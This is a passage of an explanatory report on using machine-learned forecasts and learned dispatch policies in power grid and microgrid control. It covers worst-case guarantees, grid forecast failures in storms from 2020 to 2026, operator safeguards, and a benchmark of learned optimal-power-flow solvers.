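# Learned forecasts as advice in energy control, and what worst-case guarantees can protect

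## How forecasts guide the dispatch of grids and microgrids

Dispatch is the repeated choice of how much power each generator, battery or flexible load should deliver or draw. Operators make that choice using forecasts of demand, weather and prices, many of which now come from machine learning. In some research systems, a trained model outputs the dispatch decisions directly. Such models tend to do well in conditions that resemble their training data and can do badly in others. Researchers have therefore built wrappers, which are rules that limit how far a learned model can influence a decision. For many wrappers, they have also proved a limit on how much even a terrible forecast can raise costs. But operators also worry about overloaded lines and lost supply, and a limit on cost may not limit those.

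### Keeping supply equal to demand

A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators have to match what customers use at every moment. Any mismatch changes the grid's frequency, the number of cycles per second of the alternating current. *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, explains that all the generators on an interconnected grid turn in step and their speed sets the frequency. Surplus supply speeds them up and a shortage slows them down. Frequency has to stay within very tight limits. Britain's are 0.5 Hz either side of 50 Hz, and *What is frequency?*, from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British system, gives a tighter working target of 0.2 Hz.

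Several mechanisms keep electricity supply and demand in balance. Devices called governors automatically adjust many generators when grid frequency changes. California's grid operator, CAISO, sends correction signals to some plants as often as every four seconds, according to its market rulebook, the *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2026). It recalculates dispatch less often, every five minutes. Operators aim to meet demand cheaply as well as safely. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* describes a duty to use the cheapest power available at any given time.

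National Grid ESO, which ran the British electricity system before NESO, described three teams that work in sequence. Forecasters begin estimating demand weeks before dispatch and refine the estimate until a day ahead. A strategy team then works out which circuits and generators will be available, and an energy team carries out the dispatch in the last four hours.

Controllable sources have to follow net load, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar output. Net load can change much faster than demand, because clouds or sunset can cut solar output while people keep using electricity. Generators cannot always keep up, because each has a ramp limit, the fastest rate at which it can change its output. The ramp cost is the cost of the fuel and wear caused by that change. Operators also keep reserve, which is capacity held back to cover forecast errors and equipment failures. NERC counts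 generators that are already running and can deliver within ten minutes as one form of reserve.

A microgrid is a small local network with its own generation, and often storage, that can run connected to the main grid or alone. While connected, it can import whatever power its forecast missed, but alone it has to cover every forecast error with its own equipment. Similarly, a water utility with no neighbours needs standby pumps as large as its biggest running pump, while connected utilities can share theirs.

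### The dispatch problem, greedy control and MPC

Let x_t stand for the output of the generators at time step t, and f_t(x_t) for the running cost, mostly fuel, of producing it. Every unit of change in output costs α. Over T steps the operator wants to minimise

Σ (t = 1 to T) [ f_t(x_t) + α · |x_t − x_(t−1)| ]

while output meets net load and each generator stays within its capacity. Christianson, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust machine-learned algorithms for efficient grid operation*, use this form for a plant with three gas turbines and a steam turbine that must supply both electricity and steam. The ramp term is what makes the problem hard to solve one step at a time. Without it, and without ramp limits or storage, the cheapest choice for each hour would also be the cheapest choice for the day. A separate decision, unit commitment, settles which generators to switch on in the first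 place.

A greedy controller minimises f_t at each step and ignores later steps. It needs no forecast and resembles the single-step dispatch that many grid operators use.

The main alternative is model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC controller finds the cheapest plan for the next several steps as though the latest forecast were correct, carries out only the first step, and then plans again with new information. *Dynamic Energy Management* (2019) presents MPC as a method that tolerates forecast errors, which it can do because it keeps replanning.

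California's grid operator, CAISO, follows this pattern. It optimises over many five-minute intervals, reaching at least through the next hour, and issues binding instructions only for the next interval. CAISO acknowledges in its rules that a generator may be instructed to move in the opposite direction from the immediate change in demand because of conditions forecast for later in the window.

### A worked example

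An example isolated microgrid has one generator and one solar array, and its demand is 100 kW for four one-hour steps. Fuel costs $0.20 per kWh, and each kilowatt of change in the generator's output costs $0.15. The generator starts at 100 kW. It may produce more than the net load, but the operator then turns down the solar array and wastes the extra fuel.

Solar output is zero in step 1 and 40 kW in step 2, so net load falls from 100 to 60 kW. In steps 3 and 4, either the clouds return and net load goes back to 100 kW, or the sky stays clear and net load stays at 60 kW.

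Suppose the clouds return. The greedy controller follows net load down and up again, burning $72 of fuel and paying $12 in ramp cost, for a total of $84. MPC with a correct forecast keeps the generator at 100 kW through the sunny hour. This burns $8 more fuel but avoids the ramp cost, for a total of $80.

Now suppose the sky stays clear. The greedy controller drops to 60 kW and stays there, for $62, the lowest possible cost. An MPC controller whose forecast wrongly shows clouds returning holds the generator at 100 kW in step 2. If it gets the same forecast in step 3, it holds again, and it ramps down only in step 4, when there are no later steps to plan for. The total is $78, which is $16 more than with no forecast.

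| Controller | Clouds return | Sky stays clear |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no forecast | $84 | $62 |
| MPC, correct forecast | $80 | $62 |
| MPC, wrong forecast in step 2, correct one in step 3 | $84 | $70 |
| MPC, wrong forecast in both steps | $84 | $78 |

Replanning halves the damage when the second forecast is right. It does nothing when the error repeats.

These outcomes differ only in money. If the generator could raise its output by at most 30 kW per step, however, the greedy controller's drop to 60 kW would leave it at 90 kW when the clouds came back, and 10 kW of demand would go without power. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, measured this effect on a model of the Irish system with 51 generators and perfect forecasts. Using near-optimal 72-hour schedules of which units to run, they compared two ways of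 dispatching those units. Hour-by-hour dispatch left an average of 5.8 MWh unserved per test case, while planning four hours ahead left less than 0.01 MWh. Even with perfect forecasts, a six-hour window did worse than a four-hour one, because the planner assumed that the units now running would stay on, and that assumption becomes less reliable further ahead.

Something close to the bad case in the table has happened to a real battery. *Real-Time Dispatch Multi-Interval Optimization* (Kalaskar and Bautista Alderete, 2021), CAISO's account of its look-ahead dispatch, describes a battery whose owner had asked for at least $120 per MWh to discharge. The market instructed it to discharge at $36.25. The apparent loss for that interval was $1,046, but the plan offset it with an expected gain of $1,239 from recharging at low prices over the next hour. After the battery had discharged, solar output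 changed, the expected congestion on a transmission line eased, and the low prices never came.

### Forecasts that feed an optimiser, and policies that replace it

Machine learning is used in dispatch in two main ways. More commonly, a model forecasts demand, weather or price, and a conventional optimiser such as MPC, which still contains an explicit description of the generators and their limits, turns the forecast into decisions. Less commonly, a learned policy takes in the current conditions and outputs the dispatch directly. Both the forecast and the policy's output count as advice, meaning that a controller may use them but nobody guarantees their accuracy.

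Forecasters usually train their models for accuracy, but Xu, Chu and Teng (2025) argue in *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* that this overlooks how forecasts affect operating cost and feasibility. In the microgrid above, for example, a forecast made in step 2 that puts later net load 40 kW too high costs $8 when the next forecast corrects it, while one that puts it 40 kW too low costs $4. A standard accuracy score would rate the two equally. Xu and colleagues favour training the model on the cost of the decisions its forecasts lead to. They also cover a hybrid in which the optimiser contains a learned model, for instance one that replaces a slow calculation of grid stability.

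The usual reason for replacing the optimiser altogether is speed. When running costs are nonconvex, meaning that a locally cheapest plan need not be the cheapest overall, MPC's computation can grow exponentially with the horizon length. On their four-turbine plant, Christianson and colleagues timed MPC at about 45 minutes for one day of decisions. Greedy control took about 30 seconds, and a neural network they had trained to imitate MPC took under two seconds. But a day has 96 quarter-hour steps, so MPC needed about 28 seconds for each, well within the fifteen minutes available. Speed matters more on bigger systems, on longer horizons, or when an operator wants to compare hundreds of possible futures.

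On the Irish benchmark, a trained policy produced a three-day schedule in about 0.07 seconds, against a median of 52 seconds for the exact solver. Pramita and O'Sullivan also tried having the policy fix only its high-confidence decisions and leaving the rest to the solver. This made the solver 3.8 to 8.5 times faster and kept the schedule's cost within 0.10–0.25% of the best known solution.

Replacing an optimiser with a learned policy adds a risk of poor decisions in unfamiliar conditions, even when the forecast is correct. Given a correct forecast of a heatwave hotter than any on record, an optimiser can still calculate the cheapest dispatch, because the arithmetic is the same at any temperature, but a learned policy has to extrapolate. Christianson and colleagues used 100 days of data to train a policy that imitates MPC. It takes the same forecasts as MPC, so it can go wrong because the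 forecast is wrong, because the day is unlike those 100, or both.

### How forecasts go wrong

A forecast error is the difference between the predicted value and the true one, and its pattern over time often matters more than its size. Random noise is the mildest case because the errors are independent of each other and average out to zero. A constant bias pushes every forecast in the same direction. Drift is a bias that grows as conditions slowly depart from the training data. For example, as rooftop panels spread through a district, a demand model trained two years earlier may overestimate midday load a little more each month. In an abrupt change of regime, the relation between the model's inputs and the true value changes suddenly, perhaps because a large customer shuts down. Bias, drift and abrupt change often result from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model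 was trained on and those in which it is used.

Forecast errors of about the same average size can push a battery off plan by very different amounts, depending on their pattern over time. Suppose a battery has to absorb every forecast error in a microgrid over a day of 96 quarter-hour steps. If the errors are independent and typically 5 kW, surpluses and shortfalls mostly cancel, and the battery ends the day about 12 kWh away from plan. If the forecast is off by 5 kW in the same direction at every step, the battery ends 120 kWh away.

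An operator can also prepare for some of these patterns better than others. The operator can estimate the typical size of noise from past records and cover it with reserve. The forecaster can estimate a steady bias from recent errors and subtract it. Drift has to be corrected repeatedly. An abrupt change does not show up in the records until it has happened.

Tests of controllers do not always reflect these differences. Christianson and colleagues present their test with degraded forecasts as a case of distribution shift, but the errors they added were independent random noise, the easiest pattern for a replanning controller to absorb. *Lost Opportunity Costs Under Ramp Stress* (Looney, Zhang and Xie, 2026) uses persistent errors, each carrying over nine tenths of the previous one. It compares look-ahead dispatch with a near-greedy design that optimises a single five-minute interval and reserves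 some ramping ability for the next ten minutes. The comparison is based on lost opportunity cost, the extra profit that generators could have made at the same prices by ignoring their instructions. On a test system with 93 generators, this cost was lower under look-ahead dispatch by a median of $12,164 when the error scale was 1%, but higher by $10,797 at 3% and $48,164 at 5%.

The reversal has the same cause as the $78 bill in the microgrid, since look-ahead dispatch acts on a longer stretch of forecast and errors grow further ahead in time. The whole system's costs may not reverse at the same point, because lost opportunity cost measures only how well prices compensate generators. Looney and colleagues also attribute the crossover to their particular implementation.

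### Consistency, robustness and what they are measured against

Theorists judge a controller that operates without knowledge of the future by comparing its cost with the offline optimum, the lowest cost achievable by someone who knew the whole future in advance. In the microgrid, the offline optimum is $80 if the clouds return and $62 if they do not. An algorithm's competitive ratio is the largest ratio of its cost to the offline optimum over all allowed inputs. The greedy controller spent 84/80 = 1.05 times the optimum on the cloudy day and exactly the optimum on the clear one, so its competitive ratio is at least 1.05 and could be higher if it does worse on some other day.

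An algorithm that takes advice needs two performance measures. Consistency describes how close its cost is to the optimum, or to the cost of following the advice, when the advice is good. Robustness is the bound on its cost however bad the advice is. A trust parameter sets how strongly the algorithm follows the advice, and the designer normally fixes it before knowing how good the advice will be.

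The standard illustration is ski rental, which Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) work through in their survey, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, and does not know how long the season will last. The offline optimum, which assumes the length is known, is to buy at once if the season will last 100 days or more and otherwise to rent throughout. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, which never costs more than twice the optimum. Energy control involves similar choices. Keeping the microgrid's generator at 100 kW under a clear sky is like renting, at $8 of wasted fuel an hour, and ramping it down is like buying.

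Suppose the skier now has a forecast of the season's length and a trust parameter λ of one half. If the forecast is 100 days or more, the skier buys on day 50, and if it is shorter, on day 200. When the forecast is long and correct, the skier pays $49 in rent and $100 for the skis, a total of $149, or 1.49 times the optimum. If the forecast is long but the snow melts after day 50, the skier still pays $149 when the optimum was $50, a ratio of 2.98. If the forecast is short but the season lasts at least 200 days, the skier pays $299 when the optimum was $100. In general, the ratio is at most 1 + λ when the forecast is right (consistency) and at most 1 + 1/λ however wrong it is (robustness), which here gives 1.5 and 3. A smaller λ improves consistency and worsens robustness, and at λ = 0.1 the guarantees are 1.1 and 11.

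Those two numbers don't show how performance changes between a perfect forecast and a hopeless one. Some theorems add a bound that rises with the size of the error, a property called smoothness. For the skier with λ at one half, the bound is 1.5 plus twice the error divided by the optimum, so a ten-day error in a long season raises it from 1.5 to 1.7. Other algorithms have no such bound. Zhao and colleagues point to one-way trading, the problem of exchanging a sum at prices that arrive one at a time, where an algorithm can have the best possible pair of guarantees and still do badly when the forecast is only slightly off. This is a serious gap for energy control, because energy forecasts normally have small errors.

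In 2018, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii gave a caching algorithm untrusted predictions and proved both consistency and robustness guarantees, and Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar did the same for ski rental. Earlier theorists had studied how many bits of information about the future an algorithm would need to do better, but the newer work allows for that information to be wrong. Zhao and colleagues date the spread of the consistency and robustness framework to between 2018 and about 2022, followed by broader kinds of predictions and applications.

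Papers in this literature define the trust parameter λ and robustness differently, so readers need to check both definitions before comparing results. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast, while in some other papers it means less. In ski rental, robustness is a multiple of the offline optimum. Christianson and colleagues instead bound the cost of their protected controller relative to both the learned policy and a baseline, a trusted conventional method that the plant's operator chooses, with an added constant.

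The usefulness of a guarantee depends on what it is measured against. If a baseline can cost 1.5 times the optimum, a controller guaranteed to cost at most twice the baseline may cost three times the optimum. A guarantee against the optimum can also be too loose to help. On the clear day in the microgrid, a robustness of 3 would allow a bill of $186, while the greedy controller, which uses no forecast and has no proven guarantee, had a bill of $62.

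A baseline can also leave out some of the grid's limits. When CAISO's normal optimisation fails to find a solution, its operators can fall back on a list of available generators in order of cost. The list accounts for how fast each generator can ramp but ignores transmission line limits.

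## What operating records show about forecast failures

On an ordinary day, grid operators forecast demand well. NESO (2026) reported an error of 717 MW for February 2026, about 1.5% of the 47.3 GW peak in its *Winter Review and Consultation 2025-26*. North American operators usually aim for no more than 3%, according to S&P Global (2023). Alison Silverstein, a consultant who once worked for the Texas and federal regulators, told S&P that average error is the wrong measure, because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". The biggest misses come with extreme weather, when power plants also fail, so the harm caused by forecast errors has to be separated from the harm caused by plant failures.

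### California, August 2020

On 14 and 15 August 2020, CAISO ordered rotating outages, in which utilities disconnect groups of customers in turn. Temperatures were 10 to 20 degrees above normal, and Courthouse News reported that large areas lost power for several hours at a time.

In the day-ahead market, where utilities arrange the next day's supply, buyers had asked for too little power. CAISO's *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* puts the shortfall at 3,386 MW at the first day's peak and 3,434 MW at the second's. Later each evening, when solar output had faded and net load peaked, the shortfalls were 1,792 MW and 3,219 MW. Bids reflect trading decisions as well as forecasts, so these shortfalls don't measure the error of any one model.

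CAISO found no single root cause for the power cuts of 14 and 15 August 2020. One factor was that demand exceeded the level the state had planned its power plants to meet. A better forecast on 13 August would not have added plants, but the extra warning may still have helped. CAISO's market monitor (2020) notes that forecasts for some later days were higher than for 14 and 15 August, yet CAISO avoided further cuts. The monitor attributes this to both the operators' actions and different market conditions.

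### Texas, February 2021

Winter Storm Uri did far more harm. Demand in Texas reached 69,871 MW, which NERC calculated was 24.9% above the forecast made before the winter, implying a forecast of about 56,000 MW. Demand would have gone even higher on the evening of 15 February, but by then ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was cutting off about 20,000 MW of customer demand.

*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) reports a joint investigation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission in the US, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It found that 23,418 MW of demand was deliberately disconnected across Texas and neighbouring states, the largest such disconnection in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. Estimates of deaths range from over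 200 to over 800, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at $80–130 billion.

Most of the shortfall came from failed plants. ERCOT averaged 34,000 MW of generator outages for more than two consecutive days, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), while US natural gas production fell 28%. The outages exceeded the disconnected demand by about 14,000 MW, so Texas would have had enough power if its plants had worked, even with a bad forecast. A perfect forecast could not have restored frozen plants, but it might have helped before the storm, since plant owners who expect a 56,000 MW peak have less reason to prepare for a 70,000 MW one. The forecast was a planning estimate, though, and no dispatch software acted on it during the storm.

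T&D World's *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event* explains that ERCOT's preliminary outage totals counted wind and solar farms at their full rated capacity. The totals therefore overstate how much power those farms would have produced.

### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott is the clearest case of trained forecasting models failing in unfamiliar conditions. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C., forecast a peak of about 127,000 MW for 23 December. Actual demand was about 140,500 MW according to S&P Global, or about 136,000 MW according to the American Public Power Association. PJM reported a forecast error of 8% for that day and 9% for the next. E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'* reported that PJM's forecast from several days ahead was 14% too low.

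PJM said its forecast was wrong because its algorithm "had never seen the conditions" of that day, a Friday just before Christmas. The temperature in some areas dropped 29°F in 12 hours, and the previous record was 22°F. MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, found no day in its December records with temperatures close to those expected. Neither operator told S&P Global what kind of model it used, but both described models that learn from past demand.

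New England is a rough comparison. Its operator forecast the Christmas Eve peak accurately. A spokesman suggested that temperatures there had been less unusual, so the software had more relevant history. New Englanders also depend less on electric heating.

The power shortage, however, came mainly from power plant failures. FERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) reports that 90,500 MW of generation was out at the same time. Grid operators in the Southeast cut off more than 5,400 MW of customer demand, the largest controlled cut in the history of the Eastern Interconnection, the network that covers most of eastern North America. On the morning of 24 December, PJM had about 46,000 MW of forced outages. These outages were three to five times as large as PJM's forecast error the previous day. The worst case in NERC's assessment before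 that winter had been about 18,000 MW, according to a FERC commissioner's remarks reported by S&P Global.

PJM did not cut off any customers, but it reduced exports to neighbours that were counting on them. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) lost some of its imports and at 5:51 a.m. ordered a cut of about 1,500 MW. It lost more imports at 6:12 and doubled the cut. TVA's cuts lasted nearly eight hours over the two days, according to slides that Heins (2023) reposted in *FERC-NERC-Regional Entity Joint Inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott*. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) attributes the blackouts at two Kentucky utilities to failed and weakened generators, curtailed imports, and the withdrawal of TVA's shared reserve. It traces the last two to plant failures that coincided with rising demand in the PJM and TVA regions. An error in one operator's forecast can therefore reduce its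 neighbours' imports.

The forecast may have mattered more in the Southeast. E&E News reported that several utilities there underestimated demand by more than 10%. On a system of TVA's size, 10% is roughly 3,000 MW, about as much as TVA cut. TVA (2023) explains that its operators use a ten-day forecast to decide how much power to buy a day ahead. A low forecast can therefore lead them to buy too little.

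Forecast errors can also contribute to plant failures. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG told S&P Global that underestimates lead operators to pass over plants that need a long time to start. In extreme cold, a plant that is already running avoids the risk of failing to start.

### Winter Storm Fern, January 2026

In January 2026 PJM made the opposite error. Gas for a winter weekend must be arranged beforehand, so PJM had until 9 a.m. on Friday 23 January to choose which gas plants would run from Saturday morning to Tuesday morning. It planned for a Tuesday peak of 147,347 MW. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) defends that figure as logical. PJM started from the previous year's record of about 144,000 MW and added about 2,000 MW for growth in demand and a similar amount for colder weather.

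Tuesday was 6°F warmer than forecast, after adjusting for wind. That day, PJM projected peaks of 144,400, 145,300 and 148,000 MW for the next three days (PA Environment Daily, *PJM Continues Cold Weather Operations, Projects Breaking Winter Peak Demand Record*, 2026), but demand never rose above 140,049 MW. The weather forecasts that PJM relied on were too cold all week, even a day ahead, so updating them did not remove the error. The same kind of repeated error defeats replanning in the microgrid example.

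School and office closures added to the forecast error. PJM publishes its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., so even a better model could not use those announcements to predict the demand peak between 7 and 9 a.m. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) also attributes below-forecast demand in Texas to closures and to extra cloud that kept some areas warmer. The 2020 lockdowns caused a similar but far larger shift. Demand fell within days because people stopped going to work, and it stayed low for weeks.

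PJM's caution led to uplift payments, which an operator makes to generators that run on its instructions when market prices don't cover their costs. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, puts uplift at $805 million over ten days. *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power 'fishing expedition'* (Howland, 2026) reports that one utility, Monongahela Power, is trying to recover $145 million and argues that PJM's advance scheduling may have broken its rules.

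The forecast accounts for only part of that bill, and nobody has published the share. PJM also scheduled plants early because some could not start reliably in the cold and gas supplies were uncertain. The monitor blames rules that let a plant earn payments for being available even if it needs 48 hours to start or must run for 96 hours once started.

The early scheduling seems to have helped. Fuel-related outages at the worst point fell from about 9,500 MW in Elliott to about 1,600 MW in Fern, and equipment failures fell from 28,000 to 18,000 MW. PJM had enough power to sell up to 3,000 MW of emergency supply to MISO. In a joint review, FERC and NERC found no significant disruption to the power system that winter but still listed load forecasting among the needed improvements. NERC's president, Jim Robb, said several problems had brought the system "close to the edge".

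### Data centres and forecasts made years ahead

Data centres have made long-range forecasts much less certain. NERC's (2026) forecast of ten-year growth in US and Canadian summer peak demand is 70% higher than its forecast a year earlier. Forecasts can also fall quickly. PJM planned to buy 6,800 MW of emergency capacity for large new customers, but the amount could drop to 630 MW after utilities cut their forecasts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Consumer advocates and the market monitor want PJM to delay its December 2026 capacity auction until it takes data centres out of the forecast. They argue that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

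These are planning forecasts, which largely depend on what customers say they will build. They affect dispatch indirectly, by determining how many plants exist when a later forecast goes wrong.

Data centre demand can also change unexpectedly within seconds. In July 2024 a fault on a Virginia power line led data centres to disconnect about 1,500 MW of demand and switch to their own backup power. No demand forecast would have predicted this drop. In its summer 2026 advice, presented to FERC (2026), NERC told operators to prepare for large computing loads to drop off when grid conditions change. NERC has since issued its highest level of alert about such losses, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*.

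### Comparing the errors

The table gives each error as a share of actual demand. For 27 January 2026, the demand figure is an upper limit, because PJM's highest demand of the storm came two days later.

| Operator and peak | Forecast made | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, February 2021 | before the winter | about 56,000 | 69,871 | 20% too low |
| ERCOT, 22 December 2022 | the day before | 67,775 | 73,658 | 8% too low |
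| MISO, 23 December 2022 | the day before | 100,033 | 105,916 | 6% too low |
| PJM, 23 December 2022 | the day before | about 127,000 | 136,000 or 140,500 | 7% or 10% too low |
| PJM, 27 January 2026 | five days before | 147,347 | below 140,049 | at least 5% too high |
| PJM, 29 January 2026 | two days before | 145,300 | 140,049 | 4% too high |
| New York, winter 2025–26 | before the winter | 24,200 | 24,317 | under 1% too low |

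New York's figures, from NYISO (2026), the state's grid operator, are a useful reminder that a cold winter doesn't always produce a large miss.

Within each storm, the large errors mostly went in one direction, but that direction differed between storms. PJM and ERCOT forecast too little demand in Elliott and too much in Fern. Operators prefer to err high. An ERCOT spokesperson told S&P Global that its day-ahead forecast usually exceeds actual demand, which makes the 2022 underestimates more striking. Public inquiries tend to follow emergencies, so the published record probably overstates how often large errors are underestimates.

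The errors lasted for days. ERCOT's forecast was 8% too low on 22 December 2022 and 4% too low the next day. PJM's error grew from 8% to 9%, and during Fern its error continued all week. The noise test by Christianson and colleagues doesn't include errors that persist like this.

Neighbouring operators also made errors in the same direction at the same time. They share weather and, to some extent, software. An ERCOT executive said the cold in Elliott came "deeper and quicker" than the national weather models had predicted. One company, Itron, supplies the software that forecasts about 65% of peak demand across nine North American operators. Shared errors matter because an operator that is short of power usually turns first to its neighbours, which may be short too.

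During Uri, Elliott and the California heat wave, forecasts underestimated demand just as supply ran short, and the same weather caused both. How much a forecast error matters then depends on the spare margin. For the winter of 2026–27, PJM (2026) expects a peak of 147,500 MW, exports of 3,200 MW and 182,426 MW of operational capacity, leaving about 31,700 MW spare. A repeat of Fern's outages, which reached 24,273 MW, would reduce that to about 7,500 MW, and a 5% underestimate of demand would use up the rest. With Elliott's 57,000 MW of unavailable plant, PJM would be short even with a perfect forecast, unless it could import power or get customers to use less.

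### What protects dispatch today

Reserves are the first protection. NERC requires operators to hold at least enough to replace the largest single loss of supply they expect to face, and operators hold more in bad weather. During Fern, PJM kept an average of 9,981 MW available within 30 minutes. Its 2022 forecast miss was about that large, so the same reserves would have left nothing to cover the plant failures. Operators can also start more plants during the day, but only those that start quickly.

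Operators also override the normal schedule by hand. Before the coldest days of Fern, PJM asked the owners of about 90 oil-fired generators, totaling some 5,000 MW, to save their fuel for emergencies. In New York, NYISO called on extra plants just after the day-ahead market closed because the gas system had little flexibility left. ERCOT now starts plants earlier in extreme weather and holds more reserve. In December 2025, it began to schedule reserves and energy together in real time, including from batteries.

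The optimiser that turns a forecast into instructions is also a safeguard. It enforces the limits of each generator and the main transmission lines, so a bad demand forecast can't make it instruct a generator to exceed its capacity. But a bad forecast can leave too few plants running, and then there may be no feasible schedule. In that case, optimisers usually relax a limit at a very high penalty price, so that operators still get a schedule and can see where the problem is.

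When the normal process fails, operators use fallback rules, such as CAISO's list of generators in order of cost. NERC defines three levels of emergency for power shortages. At level 1, an operator has committed all its available resources. At level 2, it is using measures such as paid reductions in demand. At level 3, it is cutting off customers or about to. MRO's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact* credits extra generation, curtailed transfers and demand reductions with keeping MISO and its western neighbour SPP from reaching level 3 during the storm.

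The emergency measures also depend on forecasts. On the morning of 24 December 2022, PJM estimated that its demand reductions had saved 7,400 MW, but later found that they had saved about 3,500 MW.

After Fern, PJM and some market participants wanted the cost of the extra precautions reflected in market prices instead of in separate uplift payments. Romero Luna estimated that a $200 rise in both energy and reserve prices over the ten days would have cut uplift payments by about $300 million but added $5.9 billion to energy costs. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the two prices rise together and that nothing else changes.

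### Learned systems in service and the rules that cover them

Grid control uses machine learning mainly for forecasting. In the emergencies above, learned models supplied some of the demand estimates, while conventional optimisers and human operators determined what plants should do.

ERCOT's handling of Winter Storm Elliott is the best-documented case of an operator using a fallback forecast. On 6 December 2022, ERCOT upgraded its main forecasting system, which was made by Itron. The new version counted the effect of holidays twice, which made its forecasts too low. Staff noticed in the days before the storm and relied on other forecasts, including one from a General Electric backup system. Itron denied that the software was at fault and said that ERCOT had not had time to test the new features thoroughly.

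ERCOT had a good reason to switch from the Itron models to its backup models, but the backups used only one provider's weather forecast. Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, concluded that they produced larger errors than the Itron models would have. ERCOT later planned to look for another supplier of backup forecasts. A wrapper's fallback likewise helps only if it is reliable in the conditions that trigger it.

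Public accounts of learned policies that act directly on power equipment are much rarer. One well-described example is a system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described in 2018, which controls the cooling equipment, a flexible load, in some Google data centres. Every five minutes it chooses the settings that it predicts will use the least energy within safety limits. The building's own control system checks each instruction against limits set by its operators, who can return to the ordinary rules at any time. A cooling system is easier to control this way than a grid, since temperatures change slowly and a mistake affects one building.

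NERC's operating standards apply whether or not an operator uses learned forecasts, and an operator that relies on a bad model still has to keep the system within its limits. Control rooms must have certified staff, and operators must assess transmission conditions at least every 30 minutes. TOP-002-5, a standard that took effect in October 2025, also requires a plan for extreme cold that includes an hourly forecast for the next five days and a method for choosing the reserve margin.

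The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A learned controller that disconnects customers to protect overloaded lines would probably count, but a demand forecast that helps to choose the cheapest plants probably would not, even though a bad forecast could contribute to a shortage. Makers of high-risk systems have to manage their risks, allow for human oversight and make them robust, for example with backup or fail-safe plans. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

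### No second run of the same day

A forecast doesn't change the weather, so anyone can score it after the event. ERCOT could therefore compare its backup with the system it had set aside. But a dispatch decision determines which plants are warm, how much fuel they have left and how much a neighbour can import, so nobody can observe how the same day would have gone under a different controller.

Romero Luna credits PJM's cautious scheduling with the fall in fuel-related outages between Elliott and Fern. The sequence of events fits that, but other conditions also changed. The coldest average wind-adjusted temperature across PJM's region was −7°F in Elliott and 0°F in Fern. Gas production in the Northeast fell by about 30% in Elliott and 5% in Fern. During Fern, new winter standards were also in force, and federal emergency orders let some plants run beyond their pollution limits. The records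 don't show how much of the fall in outages was due to the scheduling.

Blackouts also hide part of the data. Once an operator cuts off customers, meters record the power delivered, not the power people wanted, so researchers can only estimate the forecast error during the worst hours of Uri. Successes are hard to find in the records too, because there is usually no inquiry when a learned forecast prevents a shortage. To compare controllers under the same weather, plants and demand, researchers have to run them on a simulated grid.

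## How learned dispatch degrades in controlled tests

In a controlled test, researchers give a trained model inputs that differ from its training data, without retraining it. They know the right answer for every input, so they can measure how far the model falls short. None of the models in these tests has a wrapper with a proved limit on cost, although a few add a correction step that checks their output against the grid's limits.

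### Optimal power flow

The microgrid in the worked example had no power lines that could overload. On a larger grid, power spreads over every available path according to the lines' electrical properties, so operators relieve an overloaded line mainly by changing how much each generator produces. Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest dispatch that respects these network limits. Engineers describe the grid as a set of buses, the points where generators, customers and lines connect. Given the demand at every bus, a solver chooses each generator's output P to minimise

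Σ (over all generators) [ c₂·P² + c₁·P + c₀ ]

where c₂, c₁ and c₀ are that generator's cost constants. Power flowing into each bus must equal power flowing out, every generator and every voltage must stay within its range, and no line may carry more than its rating.

The full version, AC-OPF, also tracks voltages and reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy but helps hold voltages up. Its equations are nonconvex, and solvers can be slow on large networks. DC-OPF is a simpler model of the same alternating-current grid, despite its name. It treats all voltages as equal and ignores the lines' resistance, which makes the flow on each line a linear function of what the generators produce. It is quicker to solve, but its solution may break limits on the real grid.

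A learned dispatch solver is a policy that turns the demand at every bus into generator settings. It is trained on thousands of solved examples.

### Thirteen learned solvers on three grids

*ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 such methods, 11 on DC-OPF and 12 on AC-OPF. Three only fit the solved examples: linear regression, a standard neural network, and a graph network whose structure follows the grid's connections. Six more build costs or physical limits into training, for example by penalising a network whenever its dispatch would overload a line. One of the six uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a reward.

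The last four methods add a calculation after the prediction. In the DC tests, one method moves the predicted dispatch to the nearest dispatch within the limits (projection). In the AC tests, one method adjusts generators that exceed their reactive limits, and another runs a conventional solver whenever the prediction fails a check (recovery). The fourth, used in both sets of tests, predicts which limits will bind and then solves the simpler problem that remains.

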